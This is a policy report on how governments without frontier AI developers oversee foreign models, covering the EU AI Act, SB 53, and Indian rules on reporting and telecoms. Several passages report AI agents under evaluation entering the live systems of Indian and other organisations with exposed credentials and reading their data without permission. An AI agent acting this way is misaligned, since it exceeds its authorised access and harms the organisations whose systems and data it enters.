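# Monitoring frontier AI from countries that do not host the leading developers

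## AI systems built in one country and used in another

Companies in the United States and China train most frontier AI models. People in nearly every other country use these models through chat services, through software that other firms build on them, or by running their own copies. The governments of those countries have to deal with the effects but have no direct authority over the developers.

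Where a model is developed matters because its behaviour depends not only on how people use it but also on abilities it acquires in training, which every product built on it inherits. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) gives the example of sexual imagery of children. A model's training data and safety tuning determine whether it can produce such images. The developer settles both in one place, but the images can appear wherever the model is available. A government can prosecute the person who requested them and order a local website to remove them, but it cannot easily inspect how a developer in another country chose the training data.

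### Terms

A general-purpose AI model is one trained on large amounts of data that can do many different tasks and that others can build into many products. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 made this a legal category. Frontier AI means the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier AI models. Its home state is the country where it is headquartered and which has direct legal authority over it.

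Capability is hard to measure before a model exists, so legislators often use the amount of computation in training as a proxy. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The EU presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 state law on frontier developers, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and South Korea uses the same figure together with two other tests. A large part of the appeal of these thresholds is that developers can work out before training whether a model will exceed them. However, training computation is only loosely related to capability, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. SB 53 therefore requires California's Department of Technology to reassess the definitions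 every year, starting by January 2027, according to the copy of the act in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025).

Legal duties can apply at two levels. A model-level duty applies to the company that trains the model, which might have to check before release whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A use-level duty applies to those who deploy, buy or distribute an AI product, such as a bank that uses one to score loan applicants. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues compared, only the EU and South Korea make a duty depend on a property of the model itself.

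A middle power, in the sense that matters for this subject, is a country or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but has weight as a market, a regulator or a participant in international talks. Usage varies. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, applies the term to advanced economies, roughly the G20 without the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues go by a country's position in the AI industry and leave its wealth aside, which lets in Kenya and Nigeria, both of which are drafting demanding rules for AI providers. Their version picks out the shared problem better: each of these governments faces models from companies it can neither license nor tax. (The second half of that is a little strong, since a country can tax what a foreign company sells inside it.)

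### The life of a model, and who has authority over it

Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips in a data centre, and several countries have authority over parts of that process. The United States controls exports of the leading chips, which US companies design; Taiwan has authority over the factories that make most of them; and the country where a data centre stands can set conditions on its land, power supply and operator. Middle powers have data centres but depend on other countries for the chips inside them. India's shared national pool, for example, had passed 45,000 graphics processors by June 2026, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026). Leicht argued that a middle power's access to chips, model weights and online services depends on the trade policy of the two great powers, and the United States later restricted such access through export controls in June 2026.

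During training, the developer's home state is almost the only government able to regulate the model. SB 53 applies to anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above its compute threshold, which counts later fine-tuning as well as the original run. The law's heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including how they secure unreleased model weights. These rules can bind a company before it has a product. At that point, a foreign government has no sale or user on which to base a similar duty, although a developer that already sells an older model in the country could lose business there.

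Companies then use the model internally, to do their own work and to find out what it can do. At this stage, SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The act exempts these reports from the state's public records law. Officials may pass incident reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. AGORA's copy of the act does not list any foreign government among the recipients.

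On 15 October 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, issued a warning about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. Agents still under research and evaluation had used exposed credentials to enter the live systems of several Indian organisations, where they read business records and personal data. None of the organisations noticed, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. The government learned of the intrusions from the developers, who chose to report them after internal reviews. Indian rules require organisations to report a cyber incident within six hours of noticing it, so they don't cover incidents that go unnoticed. Days later, according to The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents target Indian systems*, it was still not public whose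 agents they were, which organisations and sectors they had entered, what data they had read and for how long.

California's law would probably not have required disclosure either. It defines critical safety incidents as those involving death or injury, a catastrophe causing more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises the risk of such a catastrophe. Quietly reading a foreign firm's records does not appear to meet any of these criteria. Sandeep Shukla, who directs the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, instead blamed organisations that had failed to do their job, in comments to The Indian Express. Better-kept credentials might well have stopped these agents, but the Indian government would not have learned of the agents that way.

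SB 53 treats a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party for use. By then, the developer must have published a report on the model's intended uses and, if it is a large developer, on its risk assessments. Access for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a company can show an unreleased model to a foreign testing body without triggering those duties. Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI* notes that China requires generative AI services to pass a government security check before launch. Other countries can apply extraterritorial rules once a model is released. These rules bind a company established abroad because it serves people or markets in the country that made them.

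How a developer releases a model affects who can examine it and who can cut off access to it. Users of a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can cut them off, by choice or on its home state's orders. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and examine the model. Foreign officials can test it without asking permission, and nobody, including the home state, can recall it.

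A country has full authority over the banks, hospitals and ministries that use AI models there, even if the models were built abroad. India's telecom regulator, for example, has drafted rules for operators that use AI in their networks. Barik explains in *Why India wants telecom operators to report critical AI cybersecurity incidents* that operators would be responsible for this AI whether they built it or bought it. They would have to assess it before deployment and report serious incidents to the regulator. An operator under such a rule can shut down a faulty system or refuse to buy it, but it cannot retrain a model that belongs to a company in San Francisco. The rule can therefore influence the developer only by changing what its customers are willing to buy.

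### The United Kingdom, France and Canada

The United Kingdom is hard to classify as a host or non-host country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters and much of its research staff in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is in California. British law covers the London offices and staff, and Parliament could in principle place a duty on the British company. However, Alphabet controls the budget and computing power and could move the work. Schwab and colleagues count the United Kingdom among the countries that host no frontier developer, a judgement based more on control than on geography.

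France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, both of which train general-purpose models and release them. Going by outside estimates of training compute as of July 2026, Schwab and colleagues place both companies below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, and so treat both countries as middle powers. Mistral has released a larger model since. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that the company trained it over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Those figures allow a rough check. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, and two months is about 5.2 × 10^6 seconds:

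4,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 5.2 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP

That figure is an upper limit, because it assumes every chip ran at full speed throughout. Real training runs usually achieve less than half of it, which gives about 2 × 10^25, or perhaps double that if Mistral used a lower precision at which the chips run faster. Mistral was also still training the model when it opened the preview on 6 October. Under any of these assumptions, the model is probably above the EU's threshold and below California's.

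The model's test results are also mixed. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported early results in which Mistral Large 4 trailed GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, on a software engineering benchmark but tripled its score on a legal one. France is therefore an outsider with respect to OpenAI but, through the EU, has home-state authority over a company not far behind. Mistral offered state authorities a private channel to test the model's cyber abilities before it published the weights later in October. One of its executives told Journal du Net that a reason for publishing was that it is much harder to cut people off from a model once copies are all over the internet. That reason matters to any country worried about losing access.

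### India and other countries with large AI workforces

India has one of the world's largest software workforces, a huge population of users and no frontier developer. It is building its own foundation models, but Shinde (2026), in *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test*, describes it as still mainly a deployer of models from elsewhere. Its IT industry builds on these foreign models, as do its global capability centres, the offices where multinational companies have Indian staff do their software and support work. The government therefore has reason to want oversight of foreign models, but also to be cautious, since a broad AI law could burden the firms that build on them. It is unclear how much Indian engineers could add to oversight, despite their numbers, because being skilled at building on a model does not give them the right to examine its internals.

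Schwab and colleagues found that seven other countries with large AI workforces face versions of the same problem but respond differently. The United Kingdom has more provisions on general-purpose AI than any other country they studied except Australia, but none of its binding provisions applies to model developers. Canada has set up a public body that evaluates models with their developers' agreement. France, where Mistral is based, takes its binding rules on these models from the EU and adds only advisory texts. Germany does the same but has no comparable developer. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has told financial firms to report suspicions that involve deepfakes or other generative AI. Japan has produced 25 provisions, none of them in binding law. South Korea is the only one of the seven to have passed its own law imposing binding duties on model providers.

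### Monitoring and regulation

Monitoring means knowing what developers are building and what it can do, while regulation means imposing requirements, and a government can do either without the other. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or a similar public body that tests models for dangerous capabilities and develops ways to measure them. The European AI Office is the only one of these bodies with powers to act on what a test finds. A telecom regulator, by contrast, can impose duties on operators while knowing very little about the underlying model. Incident reporting rules combine monitoring and regulation by requiring that an authority be told, within a set time, about serious harm caused by an AI system.

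In November 2026 CERT-In published 107 pages of guidelines for auditing AI systems, addressed to all developers and service providers, including the US companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Mint reported that the guidelines legally bind only the auditors on CERT-In's approved list. An Indian company's auditor may now ask better questions about the foreign model it uses, but the guidelines don't legally require the developer to answer them.

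Indian specialists disagree about whether to build a regulator or testing capacity first. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured told Shinde that he wanted an independent regulator able to demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay an unsafe release. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, would keep model-level rules voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains at frontier scale or a deployed system does systemic harm. He would put the effort into people and laboratories that can reproduce failures in the models Indian banks and ministries already buy. "Law should follow a body that can actually test," he said. Mangalwedhe has the better case on sequence, since a regulator cannot order a fix for a fault it cannot find. The power of delay that Padmanabhuni wants would also be limited, because a regulator in New Delhi could hold up a release in India while the developer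 went on using the model at home.

### Five approaches

Governments outside the home states have five broad options, and most combine several. They can apply existing law to how people and firms use AI, as India has largely done through its sector regulators since it issued governance guidelines in November 2025. The EU and South Korea have gone further by placing legal duties on developers, including those abroad. Public institutes can test foreign models, usually with the developer's consent, which gives governments knowledge they could not get by legislating. A country can also bargain for guaranteed access to foreign models or build its own. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported in November that India may ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prioritise Indian models. Finally, governments can act jointly by sharing test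 methods and incident reports and setting common conditions for market entry.

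## Regulating how AI is used under existing law

If an Indian bank uses an American model to decide who gets a loan, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) can ask questions about it without an AI law, because it already supervises the bank. To regulate AI under existing law, a government has its current regulators tell the firms that use AI what to check, record and report, rather than regulating the developer.

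### The case for starting with the users

Supporters of this approach argue that harm happens where AI is used. If a lender in Pune uses a model hosted in California to refuse someone a loan, the lender has a record of the decision and could lose its licence. The risk also depends on the use. DSCI, the data security body of India's software industry association Nasscom, argued in a submission on AI in telecoms that regulators should judge self-driving cars differently from surgical robots, based on the risks of each application.

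Existing regulators also have influence over firms, which a new AI authority would need years to build. A financial supervisor keeps a register of the firms it licenses, talks to them routinely and has a mandate to prevent the harms its guidance describes, so a bank that ignores the guidance can expect questions at its next inspection. Schwab and colleagues found five financial-sector documents on general-purpose AI in the jurisdictions they studied. None is a statute, but the researchers classed 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable because the issuing body has powers over the firms it addresses. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, a bank could lose its licence for disregarding the central bank's guidance note on AI. Consumer agencies can have a similar effect. An expert on Chile told the researchers that companies there at first resisted the national consumer agency's recommendation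 on AI transparency, but that chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI.

Another argument against a broad AI law is that it would burden local firms that build on foreign models. Chetan Mangalwedhe of TalentiFi-X told Shinde that, for this reason, he would make rules binding where firms deploy AI, particularly in hiring, credit, insurance and public services. An official at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) gave Hindustan Times a similar reason for letting sector regulators go ahead. "You can be a little tight in some of those critical sectors," the official said, but "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone".

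The first two arguments are strong. The cost argument works against a blanket law but much less against a law that applies only to companies training the largest models, since India has no such companies. Sector rules also impose costs on local firms, which bear every duty in them. For example, the Indian telecom regulator's draft rules would make an operator responsible for a foreign model but give the developer no new duties. That may still be the right trade-off if the operator is the only party the government can reach.

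### India's AI Governance Guidelines

India has worked out this approach in more detail than most countries. MeitY appointed a drafting committee in July 2025 and published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that November. (Some later official statements date them to February 2026, the month India hosted the AI Impact Summit.) The guidelines contain seven principles, recommendations, an action plan and practical guidance for companies and regulators. One principle, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution, other things being equal.

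The committee reviewed Indian law on information technology, data protection, intellectual property, competition, media, employment, consumer protection and crime. According to the government's own summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the committee concluded that these laws could deal with many of the risks from AI. It also called for an urgent review of the gaps, including how the law should classify AI systems, who is liable when several companies contribute to one, how data protection principles apply to training, and what to do about copyrighted material in training data.

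The committee's findings on accountability come close to an argument against its own approach. It acknowledged that voluntary frameworks have no legal force, that firms need real pressure to comply, and that regulators need to see what happens inside companies and along the supply chain. It found that it is not clear enough how developers, deployers and users should share liability. Users often have no accessible way to complain. Its remedies include duties that depend on each company's function and the risk involved, and mandatory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors.

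In the short term, the action plan calls for the government to set up coordinating bodies, develop a risk classification suited to India, look for gaps in the law and publish a single circular listing the rules that already apply to AI. In the medium term, the government is to publish common standards, amend laws where needed and start a national database of AI incidents. In the long term, it is to introduce new laws for emerging risks. This order makes sense if existing law covers most of the risk and the remaining gaps can wait.

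The Guidelines are not binding, and Schwab and colleagues classify them as a strategy document. They contain two unusually specific ideas about advanced systems. One is controllability testing, which checks whether people can stop or override a system. Of the jurisdictions in the study, only India and the Australian state of New South Wales ask for this. The other is that a human should approve critical actions by autonomous systems.

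In April 2026 MeitY created two of the bodies the committee had wanted. The AI Governance and Economic Group coordinates ministries, and the Technology and Policy Expert Committee gives technical and policy advice. The government is also building up the IndiaAI Safety Institute for testing and research. In a review of the Guidelines' first year, Mint (2026) counted these bodies as progress but found that companies still needed clarity on liability and on how the new bodies would work with sector regulators. By then the government had moved beyond its original position, and on 8 October 2026 the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had announced a consultation on an AI law.

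### Platforms, banks and telecom operators

India's binding rules on AI come mainly from older law. In February 2026 MeitY amended the Information Technology Rules, which set conditions for intermediaries, the companies that host or carry other people's content. An intermediary that meets the conditions has "safe harbour", meaning it is not liable for what its users post. The amendment adds duties of care over synthetic content, especially deepfakes, and shortens the deadlines for removing material. An intermediary must also notify the authorities when the material involves an offence that another law makes reportable. An intermediary that fails to act loses safe harbour.

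Losing safe harbour is a serious threat to a platform with hundreds of millions of users, and MeitY could make that threat without AI-specific legislation. Schwab and colleagues found nine Indian instruments on general-purpose AI up to the end of July 2026, and only this amendment was binding. But it regulates the circulation of deepfakes, so the platform has to remove the video whichever model produced it, and the company that trained the model has no duty under the reporting provision.

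In finance, the RBI has moved from a committee report towards rules. In August 2025 its FREE-AI committee on responsible AI recommended independent audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Because a committee's recommendations do not bind banks, the Indian report was the only one of the five financial documents in the study with no enforceable provisions. In June 2026 the RBI followed it with draft guidelines on model risk, meaning losses from relying on a faulty or misused model. AI rules fit naturally there because banks already have to explain how they check their lending models. But the draft creates no duty until the RBI issues final guidelines.

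Other regulators have made narrower changes. The Securities and Exchange Board of India extended its rules on algorithmic trading by retail investors to all stockbrokers in April 2026. The insurance regulator set up a group in June to study AI governance and the protection of policyholders. Amended consumer protection rules will cover algorithmic rankings and misleading search results in online shopping from January 2027. Each rule has a clear purpose and an authority responsible for it, but the rules may not cover a company outside the regulated sectors.

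Telecoms show how slow this route can be. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) was already considering AI in 2022. RJIL (2022), which runs the Jio mobile network, asked it to wait until an advisory body had developed principles of responsible AI. That body would then advise the sector regulators. In 2023, TRAI went further and recommended an independent AI regulator. The government has not acted on this, as Hindustan Times' *Telecom regulatory body wants companies to report serious AI failures* notes.

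TRAI published its own draft guidelines on 30 October 2026 and invited comments until 27 November. An official statement, reported in The Tribune's *TRAI releases draft AI guidelines for telecom sector* (2026), presented them as a way of putting the national Guidelines into practice in telecoms. The draft covers every licensed or authorised telecom company that uses AI or plans to. Such a company would have to:

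- adopt an AI policy approved by its board, review it at least once a year and file it with TRAI within seven working days of its taking effect;
- keep an inventory of its AI systems, including retired ones, and rate each as high, medium or low risk;
- assess new systems for accuracy, robustness, fairness, explainability and resistance to changes in the model's behaviour;
- let no system into use until a designated officer has approved it; and
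- set up a safety committee under senior executives that can investigate faults and recommend shutting a system down.

Companies would also have to find out what AI is embedded in the equipment they buy and put audit and accountability clauses into supplier contracts. These requirements are the closest the draft comes to reaching AI developers. A network equipment supplier might well agree to an audit clause, but a frontier developer seems less likely to open its model to inspection for one telecom customer. Several large operators asking for the same clause would have more leverage.

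TRAI's reporting rule is more promising. It covers critical and high-severity incidents, including major malfunctions and repeated failures. Barik points out that TRAI has not yet set a deadline or format for these reports. TRAI also says that other laws will deal with violations, so the draft adds duties but no new penalties.

### CERT-In's six-hour duty

India's most general reporting duty requires organisations in many sectors to tell CERT-In of a cyber incident within six hours of noticing it. CERT-In has since issued guidelines that list AI-assisted attacks among the events that must be reported within six hours. Unlike TRAI's draft, the duty is already in force.

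It misses incidents that nobody notices, such as the intrusions by developers' AI agents that CERT-In disclosed in October 2026. A senior official later told Barik that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and that most of the affected organisations were in IT services and finance. In one case, an agent doing research with information from an American company ended up inside the systems of an IT services firm in Noida, near Delhi, that had once done back-office work for that company. In another, agents found passwords that an Indian company had stored in plain text.

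Victims elsewhere have missed similar intrusions. After reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, Anthropic reported in July that its models had broken into three organisations, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged*. Two of the three had not previously detected the intrusion. Requiring victims to report is therefore a poor way to find out about such intrusions. CERT-In has recommended, but not required, that AI developers promptly notify it and the affected organisation if an agent reaches a real system, NDTV reported.

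The same advisory also supports the existing system. CERT-In found through its own investigations that criminals were using freely available AI hacking tools against Indian organisations for money. It traced all the recent agent-driven incidents it had observed, whether by criminals or developers' agents, to ordinary lapses such as exposed credentials, forgotten software interfaces and missing multi-factor authentication, according to Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* (2026). A regulator that made Indian firms fix those lapses would reduce the danger from both kinds of incident, whoever built the model. Speed is harder to deal with, because AI tools in the criminal campaign cut the time between entry and final damage from days to a few hours. An organisation could therefore meet the six-hour reporting deadline and still report too late for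 CERT-In to help.

### Japan's procurement rules and Singapore's toolkits

Japan uses government procurement to set requirements for AI systems. Version 2.0 of its guideline on buying and using generative AI, issued in June 2026, puts testing and conformity requirements into procurement check sheets. Officials must verify a system before release and again after a major update to the model, since a developer can change a model long after a ministry has bought it. Companies can avoid these requirements by not selling to the government.

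None of this is legally binding, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". India could easily copy the check sheets, but they work because companies are in the habit of obeying, which would be harder to reproduce.

Singapore publishes AI testing methods and guidance that companies can choose whether to use. Its AI Verify framework names specific technical attacks to test for, which few government toolkits do. A starter kit from 2026 covers applications built on large language models, and other guidance deals with topics such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. A small company can use these materials without hiring a specialist to design its tests. Companies do not have to show the results to anyone. Schwab and colleagues found only one firm commitment in these documents,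 a promise in the 2023 national strategy that the government itself will test frontier models.

### What twenty jurisdictions have written into their rules

The mapping study by Schwab and colleagues, an August 2026 working paper, gives the best overall picture of how far governments have taken this approach. It covers nineteen national jurisdictions and the European Union. The researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills that either define general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or respond to risks specific to it. They found 101 such instruments as of 30 July 2026 and divided them into 382 provisions. They also recorded 205 "confirmed absences", where a completed search in a given area found nothing.

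They sorted the provisions into four areas, which follow a risk from before release until after it has caused harm:

| Area | What it covers | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | Looking for risks to a whole sector or society | Fewer than a quarter of provisions require anyone to send the results to a named authority |
| Evaluation and verification | Testing a model or system, or checking claims about it | 136 provisions, of which six are in binding law |
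| Prohibitions and monitoring | Banning uses, capabilities or outcomes, and detecting breaches | 183 provisions, of which 127 are prohibitions; 56 percent of these do not say who would notice a breach |
| Serious incident reporting | Telling someone after serious harm | 27 operative provisions and 78 confirmed absences |

Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, so most governments agree on what needs attention. But only 85 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU accounts for 26 of these, Brazil for 18, the United Kingdom for 12, South Korea for eight and India for one. By the study's count, half of the jurisdictions have no binding provisions.

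The gap is clearest in evaluation. Of the 136 provisions, 90 allow or require the company to assess itself, and only 30 provide for an independent tester (some offer both). Most that call for safety testing do not specify which test to use or what counts as failing. Only two of the six binding provisions, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework act on AI, apply to the developer of a model. Of the other four, two set up institutions without requiring anyone to evaluate anything, one has the European Commission assess certain systems itself, and one requires audits of the impact assessments for AI in Brazilian courts.

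The paper contradicts itself on the Korean act. Its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its detailed findings count Article 30 of the act as such a duty. The confusion may arise because the act places its duties on "AI business operators", which include companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. The paper also relies on a translation of the Korean text. It doesn't settle which statement is correct, so either one or two of the twenty jurisdictions impose an evaluation duty on developers. In either case, governments that rely on existing law have almost never imposed one.

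These countries have mostly given responsibility for AI to existing institutions. Of the 144 public bodies in the study, about four in five existed before they took on AI, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. A quarter of the instruments apply to a single sector, most often finance. Of the 97 provisions in these sector instruments, 25 apply to providers and four concern the evaluation of a general-purpose model, none of them enforceable. Sector regulators therefore have real power over firms that use AI but almost none over how models are trained.

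Several features of the study limit these conclusions. The researchers chose the jurisdictions for regional spread, the languages they could work in and a range of national weight, so the percentages do not represent governments worldwide. They left out defence and national security. Their categories draw partly on the EU's AI Act, so the EU is almost bound to look complete. A language model helped extract 471 of the 587 records, and a researcher checked each against the source. The number of provisions is also a poor measure of their importance, since a short clause backed by a large fine counts the same as a paragraph of advice.

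The study's most important limit for this approach is that the researchers read rules and did not observe what companies do. Japan scores zero for binding law, although its expert described companies that comply anyway. The study also leaves out general laws that do not mention AI, such as India's data protection and consumer laws, even though these apply to companies that use AI. The figure of 22 percent therefore measures only how much AI-specific governance is binding. It understates the power that existing law gives regulators, which supporters of this approach rely on.

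### Four parts of a reporting duty

Reporting is a good test of that power, because a regulator cannot act on a failure it never hears about. Schwab and colleagues divide a reporting duty into four parts: a recipient, an event that triggers the duty, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. They argue that nobody can enforce the duty in practice if any part is missing. Only three of the 27 reporting provisions they found combine a deadline with a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third is a resolution for Brazil's courts, which must report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours or face corrective orders. India has five reporting provisions, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU.

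A hypothetical case shows what these provisions would catch. Suppose an Indian lender scores applicants with a model from an American company. The developer updates the model, and the lender starts turning down sound applicants from certain districts. No personal data leaks, the lender's app keeps working and no payment looks suspicious, but several thousand people do not get loans. The main Indian channels, including those that exist only as proposals, would handle the case as follows:

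| Channel | Addressee | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence | Would it catch the loan case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In guidelines | CERT-In | Cyber incidents, including AI-assisted attacks | Six hours from noticing | None stated in the guidelines | Probably not, as nobody attacked anything |
| IT Rules | The appropriate authority | Content involving an offence that another law makes reportable | None | Loss of safe harbour | No |
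| TRAI's draft | TRAI | Major malfunctions and repeated failures of AI | Not yet set | Left to other laws | Only if a telecom company were responsible |
| National incident database (recommended) | The database, once it exists | Harm from AI, with details to be settled | None set | None, by design | Possibly |

CERT-In has the clearest deadline, but its reporting trigger does not fit the loan failure, which is a bad decision repeated thousands of times. A cybersecurity agency has no particular reason to hear about that. Schwab and colleagues expect this problem wherever a government borrows a reporting channel from another field, because the channel keeps the trigger it was designed for. TRAI's draft has the best trigger of the four because it covers AI failures even without a data breach or an outage, but it would not apply to a bank.

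The FREE-AI committee proposed incident reporting for banks as well, with deadlines that depend on severity and tolerance for firms that report in good faith. The national Guidelines take the same approach to the proposed database, so that companies can report without fear of a penalty. This is sensible because firms often know about a failure before anyone else does, and the threat of a heavy fine gives them a reason to keep quiet. But the Indian proposals would be stronger if they combined this leniency with penalties for companies that don't report.

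In the meantime, the RBI can still ask a lender about its rejections at any time, and rejected applicants can complain. But the RBI would struggle to know that there was something to ask about, because each applicant sees only one refusal and the lender may see only a small change in its approval rate.

Regulators in other countries have shown that they can define what triggers a report without a new statute. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority added generative AI and deepfakes to its existing channel for reporting suspicious activity. South Korea's voluntary guidelines for the financial sector ask firms to report immediately when an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk has happened or may happen, but they set no penalty. The RBI could combine the two ideas by requiring lenders to report serious failures of AI in credit decisions by a deadline, whatever the cause. It could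 enforce this duty, which would cover the hypothetical lender, with its usual supervisory powers.

It would not cover every company affected by the same update. A hospital, a recruitment firm and an insurer might all use the model, and each would report to a different regulator or to none. Schwab and colleagues found no instrument in any of the twenty jurisdictions that creates a body to combine such reports. India's national database could combine them if every sector regulator had to submit reports to it, but it was not operating when the researchers finished their work. For now, the developer that released the update is the company best placed to connect the failures, and India's sector rules do not require it to tell anyone.

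## Putting legal duties on developers abroad

When one model update causes failures in a bank, a hospital and a recruitment firm, the developer is the only company that deals with all three. A government can legally require the developer to look for faults before release, or to report them afterwards, as a condition of selling in the country. The EU and South Korea have done this, and India began to consider it in October 2026.

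### The case for a duty on the developer

Training determines most of what a model can do, and Schwab and colleagues point out that no single application reveals the full range. A bank that tests a model for loan decisions has no reason to check whether it can find flaws in a power company's software. Many customers could each test the model properly for their own purposes and all miss the same dangerous ability. The developer can test the whole model with its safeguards switched off, and can retrain it or withhold it from release if the results are bad.

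Developers can also act before anyone is hurt. Schwab and colleagues found that the prohibitions in their sample address what people do with a system almost four times as often as what the system can do. A government can enforce a ban on misuse only once someone has misused the model or tried to. That may be good enough for an unfair loan refusal, because a court can reverse the decision and compensate the applicant, but it is a poor way to deal with a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

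In some cases there is no customer to regulate. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents against real people and systems in ten evaluation runs. Nobody had deployed these agents in a product, so a duty on deployers would not have applied.

When a foreign developer sells in a country, that country's government has a legal basis for imposing the duty. A company in California can train a model without India's permission, but it wants Indian customers. Officials told NDTV, "If a company operates in India, it will have to follow Indian law." Complying in each extra country need not cost much, because a developer that has tested a model thoroughly for one government can send the same results to others if their rules are similar.

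The case for putting legal duties on developers abroad is strongest for abilities that could cause severe and irreversible harm. It is weaker for harms that depend on local circumstances, such as bias against applicants from certain Indian districts, which a developer in San Francisco may not think to test for. It also holds only if the government can define which models the duties cover, judge the developer's safety work and credibly threaten to exclude the developer from its market. The strength of that threat depends heavily on how much the developer earns there.

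### Which models the EU covers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Suppose a developer in California plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and intends to sell the model in France.

Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. The planned run would use thirty times that much compute. The developer must notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of meeting the requirement or learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* justifies this on the grounds that companies allocate computing power for a large run well in advance, so they can know early that they will exceed the threshold. The Californian company may therefore have to notify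 the AI Office before the model exists.

A developer can rebut the presumption, but it has to demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users.

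The European Commission must update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It had not changed it by 27 July 2026, the date of its online text of *Article 51*.

### What the developer must do

At a minimum, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model information about its abilities and limits, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint what the act calls an authorised representative, as Hogan Lovells set out in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). This is a domestic representative, a person or firm inside the territory that answers to the regulator on the foreign company's behalf. The representative gives the AI Office a point of contact within the EU, but not control over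 a laboratory in California.

Models with systemic risk carry four further duties under *Article 55*. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities; and
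- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission lists risks that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, offensive cyber abilities, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The second duty covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. For the Californian company, those risks should include what its agents might do during internal testing. It is less clear what the AI Office could do about a model that the company never offers in Europe, because the company's status as a provider depends on placing a model on the EU market.

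Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove these duties. Open-source models are exempt from some documentation rules unless they pose systemic risk, as Arab48 notes in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

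Under the act, a developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval. The developer does its own assessment and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can challenge that decision after the release. This avoids long queues for approval, but the AI Office may learn that an assessment was poor only after millions of people have the model.

### What signing the Code of Practice does

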